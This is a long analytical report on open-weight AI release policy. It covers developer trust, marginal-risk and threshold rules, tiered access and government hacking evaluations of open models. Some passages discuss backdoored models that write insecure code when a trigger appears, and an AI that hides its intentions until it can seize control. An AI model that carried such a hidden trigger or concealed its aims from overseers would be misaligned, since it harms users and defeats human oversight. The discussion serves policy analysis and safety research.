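Premises 3 and 6 make open release a fallback. If developers were reliable, open release would prevent little abuse. If outsiders could hold unreliable developers to account, the public could be protected without an irreversible release. Someone who supports openness on these grounds alone should therefore be willing to drop it if a better remedy appears. The Chatham House essay comes closest to ruling out a better remedy, arguing that only wider access to AI and wider use of it can reduce the risk of concentrated power. But it also recommends publicly funded computing and publicly owned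 models, which could widen access without any company releasing its weights.

Other reasons for openness would hold even if every developer were trustworthy. Howard's argument needs only the gap in access described in premise 2, because that gap gives outsiders a motive to steal the model or take over the company, however honest its current managers are. The letter's concern about undetected failures also applies to honest companies, since they can make mistakes. Konwinski's complaint still applies too, because making a decision well does not give a company the right to make it for everyone.

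Open release also has practical benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, mentions local use with sensitive data, research that requires direct access to a model's parameters, and adaptation to languages that commercial developers neglect. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market. People could want these benefits even from a developer they trusted completely. An argument based on them would still need premise 5, because none of them justifies a release that does more harm than good.

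The conclusion also does not specify how closed models would come to be published. Howard, the signatories of the letter and Konwinski want governments to permit open models and in some cases to pay for them, but none of them proposes a law that would force a closed company to publish. The companies that people distrust most could therefore stay closed, so much depends on what publication by other companies can achieve.

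### What the developer gives up

Premise 4 is well supported for any model whose weights are already public. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how the US government can run OpenAI's gpt-oss models on classified networks cut off from the internet, without dealing with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy. By contrast, Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model because it had not published the weights. Publication removes a developer's control whether the developer would have used it well or badly, and people who distrust the military more than they distrust Anthropic will count that as a loss.

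The main gain from open release for ordinary customers is that nobody can take the model away. The export restriction of June 2026 made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for three weeks. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports figures from the company's gateway, which routes applications' requests to many different models. When Fable 5 came back, its daily volume returned almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had not used it before. Some of the earlier users had presumably switched to other models, which takes only a one-line code change on the gateway.

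They could have moved to another closed model, so competition among closed developers also gives customers a way out, but it does not let them keep the model they were using. A laboratory that has checked its results against one version of a model needs that version, and the guide *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* suggests open weights for this reason. With open weights, other researchers can retrieve the same model years later, although an exact repeat also depends on the software, hardware and settings. In *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, David Siegel (2026), a co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, imagines asking a closed model the same question a year later and getting a different answer, with no way to know whether the world had changed "or the vendor did".

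Publication also exposes the developer to inspection. Tse and colleagues note that outsiders can compare a published model's behaviour with the developer's claims about it, and can attack it with the same tools that criminals would use. The developer cannot ban a tester whose results it dislikes. This makes it harder for a company to exaggerate how safe its model is. However, outsiders still cannot see unpublished tests and training data, or what the company does with models it has not released.

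### What the developer keeps

A company that wants power has good reason to publish its second-best model and keep the best one. It loses control of the copies it gives away, but its overall position may hardly change, and may even improve if the free model draws customers away from a weaker rival that sells something similar.

A company that publishes its models today can stop doing so later. The Chatham House essay recounts that Mistral began in 2023 as an open developer but had decided by early 2024 not to publish its latest model, Mistral Large. Siegel concedes that the companies that release weights have not promised to do the same with their most capable future systems, and writes that openness on those terms "is not a foundation; it is a favor". *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) adds that the creators of an open model still choose its training data and usage limits,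 and through those choices the values that go into it.

Defenders can answer that a closed company does not have to cooperate in order to lose power. It is enough that somebody else publishes a model nearly as good. This was the founders' original plan for OpenAI, which would publish its work and so prevent Google from having AI to itself. In 2026 the plan works better than it did then, though mostly through other companies. On 1 September the four highest-ranked models on a widely used index of AI ability were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla, which estimates that open models trail closed ones by a little over four months. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, two economists who study open technology, found in 2025 that open models usually caught up with a new closed model within 13 weeks, compared with 27 a year earlier. Their results appear in Eastwood's *AI open models have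 benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*

A gap that small limits what a closed developer can do to its customers. If the developer raises prices steeply or degrades its answers, many customers can switch to a slightly weaker model. But four months may be long enough for a company to do what people who distrust developers fear most. It can use its best model internally to design the next one, or to search other people's software for weaknesses, while no outsider has an equal model. Howard expected this kind of advantage to reinforce itself. Open models from rivals shorten the lead but do not remove it, and the company's own older models do not shorten it.

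The check also relies on developers continuing to publish, and most of them could stop. To address this, Siegel wants governments and philanthropists to pay for computing power for open research, with a rule that AI built with public funds is open by default. A public consortium in Switzerland has already trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. Konwinski admits that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest companies, but Siegel thinks that much of what the world needs does not require frontier models. He is probably right about most everyday work, but this does little to address the worry about what a company might do with a model that nobody else has.

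### Computing power and money

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made a broader objection in *Nature* in 2024. They found that nominally open AI systems are often closed in substance, and that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes up their argument. It says that a company that publishes a model's weights, but hides its data and alone has the computing power to train it, has "redistributed an artifact without redistributing the capacity to produce or contest it". Users can keep running the published model, but they must wait for someone richer to make the next one. Karpathy's worry about Google is similar, because the company with the most hardware may gain the most from what others publish.

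In July 2026 Mozilla reported that open models accounted for about a third of the world's AI use but 4% of the revenue. Krikorian thinks the fight over open models is really about this gap. Mozilla may, however, have combined a newer figure for use with an older one for revenue. The Open Source Initiative, citing the same report, puts the share of use at 20%, and Nagle and Yue had earlier found about 20% of use and 4% of revenue on OpenRouter. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of global spending on running AI models and attracts people who like to switch between them. Vercel's gateway has more recent figures for both use and revenue, measured in the same place.

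| Source | Where and when | Open models' share of use | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue, in Eastwood | OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | about 20% | about 4% |
| Mozilla | General estimate, published July 2026 | about 33% | 4% |
| Vercel | Vercel's gateway, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |

All three sources report that open models have a much smaller share of revenue than of use, but openness may still limit developers' power. Nagle and Yue found that a million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) cost $1.86 on average from a closed model and 23 cents from an open one. At those prices, open models that handled a fifth of the tokens would bring in only about 3% of the revenue. Open models earn little largely because they are cheap. Anyone with the hardware can offer the same weights for less, which limits what the developer can charge and so reduces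 its power over customers.

Revenue matters more for the future because it helps pay for the next generation of models. The four largest developers took 89% of the spending on Vercel's gateway in July, their lowest combined share in at least seven months, and Anthropic alone took 65%. The newest open models from Moonshot and Z.ai had begun to earn significant revenue. If this continues, more companies will be able to afford frontier training. For now, the spending figures are stronger evidence for Widder, Whittaker and West's view of who can build powerful AI than for the idea that today's users are trapped.

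Users' hardware sets another limit. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how countries without specialised chips can download smaller models and adapt them on ordinary servers, which gives them a degree of independence they could never get by training a model from scratch. But these smaller models are less capable. By Mozilla's count, the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the leader on the same index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 below. The cost of any fixed level of ability is falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the measure, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI cited in the paper. A user with a modest budget can therefore hope to run last year's best model at home, but not this year's.

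Supporters of openness can point out that more people now take part in developing AI models. On its own platform, Hugging Face (2026) found that industry's share of model development fell from around 70% before 2022 to about 37% in 2025, while independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% to 39%. Most independent developers cannot afford to train a large model, so many of the models they publish are probably adapted from ones that companies released. This lets more people shape how AI is used, but control over what the underlying models can do has spread much less.

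### The software around the model

An AI model that books travel or edits files works inside a program called a harness, which determines what the model can see, remember and do. Mozilla's July report found that changing the harness can affect performance more than switching models. Krikorian believes that power is moving from the model to the harness, and that the large closed developers are keeping control of the harness for themselves. He compares their customers to farmers who bought their tractors outright but found that the manufacturer still controlled the software.

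A business could therefore run an open model and still depend on one supplier, because years of its records and instructions are stored in that supplier's harness. Krikorian wants developers to build on open harnesses, store accumulated memory in portable formats, and keep a second model ready. This is good advice, but it is also an admission that users need more than published weights to be independent.

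Distribution and support matter as well. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, but 51% had put one into a working product, compared with 63% for closed models. The firm that ran the survey blamed a lack of tools and support more than the quality of the models. Other companies can supply these for an open model. Nagle compares them to Red Hat, which did so for the open-source operating system Linux. With a closed model, outsiders can improve only the parts the developer lets them access.

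### Hidden behaviour

The developer that publishes the weights may be the one people distrust. It could train a model to behave normally until it meets a rare trigger, such as the name of a particular company, and then to write code with a security hole. Testers who did not know the trigger might never come across it. Having the weights would give them more ways to look, but the industry letter's comparison with open-source software is weakest here, because a programmer can read source code, while nobody can read what a model was trained to do from trillions of numbers.

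Accidental flaws spread in a similar way, so open models can also become single points of failure. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rely on a few open models, they inherit the same biases and security weaknesses and may all fail together. Z.ai's part in this warning counts for more than a competitor's would because Z.ai publishes weights itself. A correction to an open model helps only those who install it. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

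The defenders' best reply is that closed models can hide the same things more easily. Under the Anthropic policy that Konwinski criticises, the company could have given selected users worse answers without telling them. A closed developer can start such treatment one day and end it the next, before anyone has gathered evidence. Published copies stay the same, so investigators in different countries can examine them for years, and one discovery can warn everyone. A user can also run the model on a machine with no outside connection, so that it cannot send anything back to its maker. (That precaution is of less use if the model writes software that the user later installs elsewhere.)

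This reply works if the two developers are equally untrustworthy, because outsiders have a better chance of catching a deception in the open model. It does not show that an open model from an unknown company is safer than a closed one from a company with a good record and a legal presence in the customer's country.

### Trust in everyone

Critics often say that people who make this argument doubt a handful of companies will resist the temptation to misuse AI, yet would trust everyone with it. Open release would give the same technology to millions of people, some of whom are certainly criminals.

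Howard answers that "most people are not Bad Guys". He expects the great majority to use powerful models to create and to protect, and he thinks society is safest when experts everywhere can work on threats with the full power of AI. He compares wide access to AI with universal education and the vote, which earlier elites also considered too dangerous to share. Brockman similarly suggests that agents of equal strength would keep a bad actor in check. Both arguments can hold without trust in everyone, as long as the people who defend against misuse, who are more numerous and usually have more money, can contain the people who attempt it.

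Whether well-meaning users can outweigh malicious ones depends on the kind of harm. In an election, everybody else's votes outweigh one malicious voter's. Similarly, many defenders with good models may well beat a few attackers when countering propaganda or looking for faults in shared software. Having more defenders helps less when one person can do enormous damage before anyone has time to respond. If a model helped somebody make a dangerous pathogen, a million harmless users would not undo the result. Howard would protect the equipment instead, for example by securing the machines that print DNA, which he considers much less intrusive than restricting the world's computers. This is sensible, but it would take time, and nobody could recall weights published before the work was finished.

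Developers and the general public also present different dangers. A company may be tempted to manipulate its customers, crush its competitors or gain political power, but it has little to gain from mass destruction. Some people conclude that dangerous AI would be safer with even a selfish and badly run institution than with the public, because among millions of users a few will want destruction for its own sake. Their reasoning is sound for that danger, but keeping models closed offers no protection against a company or government that wants to rule, which is what OpenAI's founders feared from Google and then from one another.

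Keeping a model closed also requires trusting strangers. Employees can access the weights, thieves may steal them, and governments can give the company orders. Tse and colleagues also argue that the danger of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning those models takes a lot of hardware and skill. If so, publishing such a model means trusting far fewer people than the entire public.

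Defenders should be careful with that last point, because the same hardware requirement keeps most honest people from running the model themselves. They can argue that honest users can rent access to it openly from competing hosts, while a criminal would prefer hardware that nobody is watching. This advantage lasts as long as the most capable open models are too big to run privately, but costs fall each year, so models of a given ability are getting closer to the point where anyone can run them privately.

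## The argument that capability and likely harm should decide

If a scrupulous developer and a crooked one released identical weights, a criminal who downloaded either copy and ran it in private could do the same damage. Some people conclude that a developer's character should not determine how its models are released. They would test every model for dangerous abilities, estimate how much harm its release would add, and use the results to decide who may have it.

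The argument from distrust assumes that publishing a model's weights prevents more harm than it causes, and this view challenges that assumption. Someone can think every AI company is corrupt and still oppose the open release of a particular model. But the view doesn't favour closed models in general. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The agency recommended that the government prepare to monitor models and act as they became more capable.

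### Capability thresholds and marginal risk

Engineers usually define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, so the most direct rule would set a limit on risk. American aviation regulators, for example, want fewer than one failure that prevents a safe flight and landing per billion hours of flight, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). A similar rule for AI might limit how much a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

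Nobody can yet estimate such chances reliably, so developers mostly use capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer must restrict a model's release or protect the model better. Testers can measure what a model can do more easily than they can predict whether anyone will use it to cause harm.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a developer first decide how much risk is acceptable. It should then work out which model abilities would push the risk past that limit, and use those abilities as thresholds when deciding about a particular model. A developer that skips the first step still makes a judgement about acceptable harm, but never has to state or defend it.

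Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. They divide the analysis into six steps:

1. Name the threat, and the people who might carry it out.
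2. Describe how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

By this method, a model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds little risk. A model that anyone can fine-tune to make sexual images of a particular person adds a lot, because doing the same with Photoshop took more skill. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws. Two years later, Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its ability to find such flaws. Even a correct analysis can become outdated within a few models.

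Capability thresholds and marginal risk can lead to opposite decisions about the same model. Suppose a developer tests how often novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help, and has promised not to publish any model that raises the success rate above 50%. Its new model raises the rate to 60%, so under that promise it must stay closed. But a rival's model that anyone can download already raises the rate to 58%, so publishing the new one would add only two percentage points. Conversely, if the best available tool raises the rate to 20% and a new model raises it to 45%, the developer could publish the new model under the same promise, even though it would more than double novices' success rate.

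Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI with one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers don't consistently say which one they use. If novices succeed 10% of the time without AI, 58% with existing models and 60% with the new model, the new model adds 50 points by the first baseline and two by the second. Both figures are accurate, but a company that wants to release its model openly will naturally prefer the smaller one.

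Kapoor and colleagues warn that their framework is not a complete rule for release. It doesn't weigh the risks of publishing against the benefits, or count what people lose when a developer keeps a model closed, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. A developer can use both tests. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it compared the model with its own capability thresholds and with other open models, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues, 2026).

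### The value of waiting

Tests seldom settle how dangerous a model is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, warns of an "evaluation gap": scores on standard tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the real world. A developer that is unsure has a reason to wait, because it can open a closed model later but can never close an open one.

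Testing a model before release can be better than releasing it immediately, even when immediate release is worthwhile. Suppose that publishing a model would bring benefits worth 100 if it is harmless and a net loss of 500 if it is dangerous, and that the developer puts the chance of danger at 10%. Publishing today has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Suppose also that three more months of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, but would reduce the benefits from 100 to 80. The developer would then publish the model only if it was harmless, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 80 = 72.

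If the tests detected the danger only half the time, waiting would still be worth 47. If the developer learned nothing from them, waiting would lose some of the benefits without reducing the risk, so the argument supports waiting only while there is something to learn.

Irreversibility also affects how strict a threshold should be. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend a margin of safety, especially for open weights. If a model would be dangerous once it matched human experts, they suggest setting the threshold about halfway to that level. They would also set some thresholds without counting safeguards, because users can remove them. If the plausible range for how much a model helps an attacker overlaps the threshold, they want the developer to collect more data before relying on the average. *Toward a Threat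 Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also concludes that every check before release matters more when the release is irreversible.

Delaying an open release quickly makes it less useful. Open models trail closed ones by about four months, so after a year's delay most users would have moved on to something better. The developer also decides whether to publish later, and it may not want to, as Meta's delay over Muse Spark suggests. A company that never meant to publish would also say "not yet", so people who distrust developers have good reason to ask that any delay for safety come with a named test and a date for the decision.

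### Amodei's proposal

In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs and called for rigorous testing of frontier models. He wrote that the release of models that fail should be "blocked or reversed", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A government can reverse only a closed model's release, so under his proposal testing would have to catch an open model's failures before release.

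In July he applied this to open weights in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory tests before release, rather than a ban, to check for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment means whether the model's own behaviour matches what people intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wrote that whether openness makes a particular model more dangerous "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He thinks testing would have to be global, and hopes China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, since it has as much to fear from them as anyone.

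Scott Alexander found this position ambiguous. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he points out that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If every such model failed the tests, the best open models would be illegal even without a ban on open models as a category. Amodei mentions new training methods that might make open models safer. How many capable open models his proposal would allow therefore depends on whether these methods work and where the government sets the pass mark.

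Amodei does care who builds a model. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build AI more powerful than America's and use it for military superiority or to repress its own people. He says the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret and hands only to the Chinese army and security services. A test before public release would never catch that model, so he wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop large-scale distillation. He would thus deny the means to build advanced models to developers he distrusts, while still judging what a developer may publish by the model's capability.

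Opponents worry about the testing system itself. David Sacks calls it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and expects long queues that would put the United States behind China, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026). In the post that prompted Sacks's remark, Amodei wrote that many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt smaller companies or less capable models. Kahn takes Amodei's side, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The restaurant comparison helps with the fear of monopoly but less with the fear of delay, because an AI model, unlike a menu, can go out of date in four months.

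### Release in tiers

A pass-or-fail rule leaves little room for a model that is dangerous in most hands but valuable to scientists. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access, with more openness for models that developers can show are safe. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank admit only approved users. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can experiment with a model without receiving its weights. National AI safety institutes would work out the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons.

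The proposal responds to how inconsistently companies make these decisions today. In 2025 Anthropic said its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Around the same time, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks do not measure what Anthropic's tests do. A shared standard would at least have put both models through the same tests.

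A single approved user who leaks the weights turns a restricted download into an open release. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, of March 2023, as proof that limits on who has the weights are hard to enforce. A sandbox avoids that problem, but its users depend on whoever runs it. It suits a scientist studying a dangerous model, but not a business that wants a copy nobody can withdraw. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too capable for any open tier, and that leaving most of the world without them might be the safest course.

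### Bioweapon deaths and safety research

In 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that its model Opus 4 could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. One AI safety researcher then argued that the case against publishing a model with this ability is less clear than it may seem.

The researcher estimated that open models of this kind would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if only closed models with good safeguards had the ability. This figure is an average over all possible outcomes, most of which involve no mass deaths. Most of the expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. Raising that chance by 0.1 percentage points a year would mean 30,000 expected deaths, and the researcher thought the increase would be somewhat larger. If a life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, 100,000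 deaths a year amount to an annual loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researcher doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights would be as large.

The case for release is that it could reduce a bigger danger, which is that AI systems will escape human control and take over. The researcher put the chance of this at roughly 30%, and expected about 20% of humanity to die from this and other causes. Open weights could help by letting outside researchers retrain models and study their inner workings, and by showing the public what AI can do. A fifth of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so reducing those expected deaths by one part in 16,000, or about 100,000, would make up for a year of deaths from bioweapons. For someone who thinks the danger is thirty times smaller, open weights would have to reduce it by a proportion thirty times larger to make up for the same deaths.

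The researcher thought release would probably do more good than harm, but declined to campaign for it because the loss of life would be large and the benefit was uncertain. The researcher advised others who mainly fear a takeover not to campaign against release either, partly because fighting the supporters of open models would use up political influence. Instead, they should press companies to keep their safety commitments, and open developers to leave virology out of the training data and support stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The researcher expected the balance to change once models could speed up AI research by about half, or survive and copy themselves without human help.

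The weakest part of this estimate is the benefit to research. Critics said that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish only small models, which become dangerously capable later than large ones, and researchers would still have most of what they need. The researcher replied that people would use larger models more as the tools improved, but agreed that the benefit was uncertain.

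The researcher would not have accepted the deaths if companies and governments had seemed likely to handle the later dangers competently. Open weights would also have been much less valuable if outside safety researchers had better access to closed models. So even someone who weighs only harms and benefits can find that the answer depends partly on how far developers can be relied on.

### Keeping open models behind

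Ben Brooks, who writes on AI policy, thinks caution will leave open models permanently behind closed ones. In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), he notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the company's best closed models, including GPT-5, which came out two days later. Meta had begun to cite safety as a reason to withhold its most capable models. If AI becomes essential to ordinary work, he expects "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies rent tools from a few companies and cannot inspect or change them.

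Brooks would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only given strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. He points out that crimes can also be stopped outside the model. For example, banks can block suspicious payments, and companies that make DNA can refuse dangerous orders.

Brooks's complaint is strongest against a rule that compares each new open model with existing ones. If developers may release only models that add nothing to what existing open models can do, open models can never advance. A fixed capability threshold need not have this effect, because regulators can raise it when defences improve. For example, they might allow more biological knowledge in open models once every DNA supplier screens its orders. But Brooks is right to worry that regulators may be slow to raise the threshold, since they get blamed for disasters and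 little credit for useful models.

His evidence is out of date. In August 2025 he wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. By February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Demanding strong evidence of danger is also harder to defend when a release can't be undone, because the most convincing evidence would be an attack.

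Brooks is closer to Amodei than his warnings suggest. If necessary, he would accept requiring frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision. They disagree about what should happen when the results are inconclusive. Amodei wants a model to meet high safety standards before release, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Brooks puts it on whoever wants to restrict the model.

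### How small risks add up

Under a marginal-risk standard, every release becomes part of the baseline for the next, a flaw that thresholds avoid. Suppose a rule lets each new model raise the yearly chance of a serious attack by a tenth. If each one does, a chance that starts at 1% will be about 2.6% after ten releases and almost 10% after 24, though no release broke the rule. OpenAI released gpt-oss after deciding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel called that standard "a moving target" for this reason.

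The blog post *marginal risk is bs* objects on moral grounds that a laboratory careless enough to have a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic does not become acceptable because another laboratory is just as careless. A reader's reply to the post shows that marginal risk can be much smaller than total risk. In its example, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and a 10% chance of having made that AI safe, and whichever developer finishes first decides everyone's fate. The chance of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so any one of the three can truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points.

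The obvious remedy is to limit total risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends that companies or regulators set a stable level of tolerable risk before they consider marginal risk. Raman and colleagues add that a developer should not justify an open release by pointing to its previous one, and that closed models are a poor baseline because their developers can withdraw them if they later prove dangerous. An open model that matched a closed one on release day would still be available after the closed one was withdrawn.

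Defenders of marginal risk reasonably reply that once an equally dangerous model is free to download, keeping a second one closed deprives honest users while criminals can still use the first. This is convincing for a near-copy of a widely available model, but few new models are near-copies. A model with the same test score as an existing one may be cheaper to run or easier to adapt, so more people could use the dangerous ability. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that companies can easily misjudge a rival's model, and that some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users even if the model is no worse than its rivals. Tse and colleagues note that later fine-tuning can further weaken a published model's safety, so a comparison on the day of release does not settle how much harm the model will do.

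A rule based only on marginal risk also gives the least careful developer the most influence, even though the rule is meant to ignore developers' characters. Once that developer publishes a dangerous model, every other company can cite it to justify releasing a similar one.

### Abuse by the developer

Most capability thresholds are based on what outsiders could do with a model. They leave out what the developer could do with it, which people who argue from distrust fear most. Raman and colleagues make a related criticism of companies' frameworks, which concentrate on catastrophic misuse and neglect slower harms such as the decay of democratic norms. When a model fails a release test, the developer still has it and can go on using it for research, for profit or on behalf of a government. The more dangerous the model, the more power this gives the few people who control it.

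According to Sacks, Amodei believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies believe it is "too powerful to centralize". Both could be right about the same model, because a system that finds flaws in almost any software would be dangerous if every criminal had it, and also if only one company had it and answered to nobody.

Supporters of thresholds can reply that a release rule has a limited purpose, and that publishing a dangerous model would not stop its developer from abusing it. Other rules could cover the developer's own use. This reply works if such rules exist and somebody enforces them. If not, keeping the model closed carries a risk that the test never measured, and people should weigh that risk before they call closure the cautious choice. Amodei concedes part of the point, since he expects AI to concentrate economic power, but he thinks open models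 solve only part of the problem because they still need expensive computing power.

### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander shares many of Amodei's fears but opposes spending political effort on restrictions now. He thinks governments are very reluctant to prepare for disasters but react strongly, even excessively, after one happens. He would therefore push for action in advance only where acting after the first small disaster would be too late.

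By this test, he would wait before banning open weights over hacking. If criminals use open models to break into companies, the damage may run to billions of dollars, but he expects the government to ban open weights long before the internet collapses. He would also wait on bioterrorism, though less comfortably. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median attack listed on Wikipedia killed no one. He reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and that a first AI-assisted attack that killed two people would cause a panic. During the wait, the public would keep the benefits of open weights, and defenders would have a chance to prove him wrong.

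Alexander identifies AI takeover as the case where waiting fails. A superintelligent AI that meant to seize control would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, so there might be no small disaster to learn from. Preparing for a takeover could also take years of research. He still does not think this risk justifies a campaign against open weights, because closed models are about six months ahead and would probably show the danger first.

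Alexander's reasoning about bioterrorism depends on somebody attempting an attack during the period when AI helps only a little. He admits that attempts are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there might be none. If terrorists made one serious attempt every three years on average, and AI took a year to go from helping a little to helping enormously, there would be about a 72% chance of no attempt in that year. With three attempts a year, the chance would fall to 5%. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and thinks the hacking alone will get people's attention. He may be right, but a government that had just suffered a wave of hacking might improve its computer security and do nothing about biological threats.

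His policy is safest for harms that are frequent and that victims can recover from, such as most hacking. It is much riskier for pandemics, because a ban passed after the first attack could stop only future releases. If the model used in that attack could also help with a far worse one, people who wanted to carry it out might already have a copy.

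## Evidence on the harm that open weights add

The best evidence is on hacking, because governments and independent researchers have compared open and closed models on the same tasks. They find that the strongest open models can do roughly what the strongest closed ones could do four to seven months earlier. There is less evidence on biology, and in both fields most of the evidence comes from tests rather than real attacks.

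### Government tests of hacking ability

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It covers two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and uses two kinds of test.

The first consists of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background who knows little about security, while the hardest eight normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

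The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack from beginning to end without help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept up with the newer Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

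AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But its ranges have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company. The comparison is also of little help in predicting whether open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps AISI had measured.

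Open models were cheaper as well. A long run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A criminal who can attack thousands of targets may prefer a cheap model to the very best one, so the lag in ability understates what open models offer such a person. (An attacker who wanted privacy would have to pay for hardware instead, and that could cost much more.)

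The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and well below that of the newest closed models. One of CAISI's two tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the fixes, and measures how powerful an attack the model can build from each. The other is a set of 285 hacking puzzles.

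| Model | Weights | ExploitBench (%) | Hacking puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2 | 65.6 |

CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for these tests. The scores therefore compare what the models can do, and a closed model would give an ordinary customer less help than it gave in the tests.

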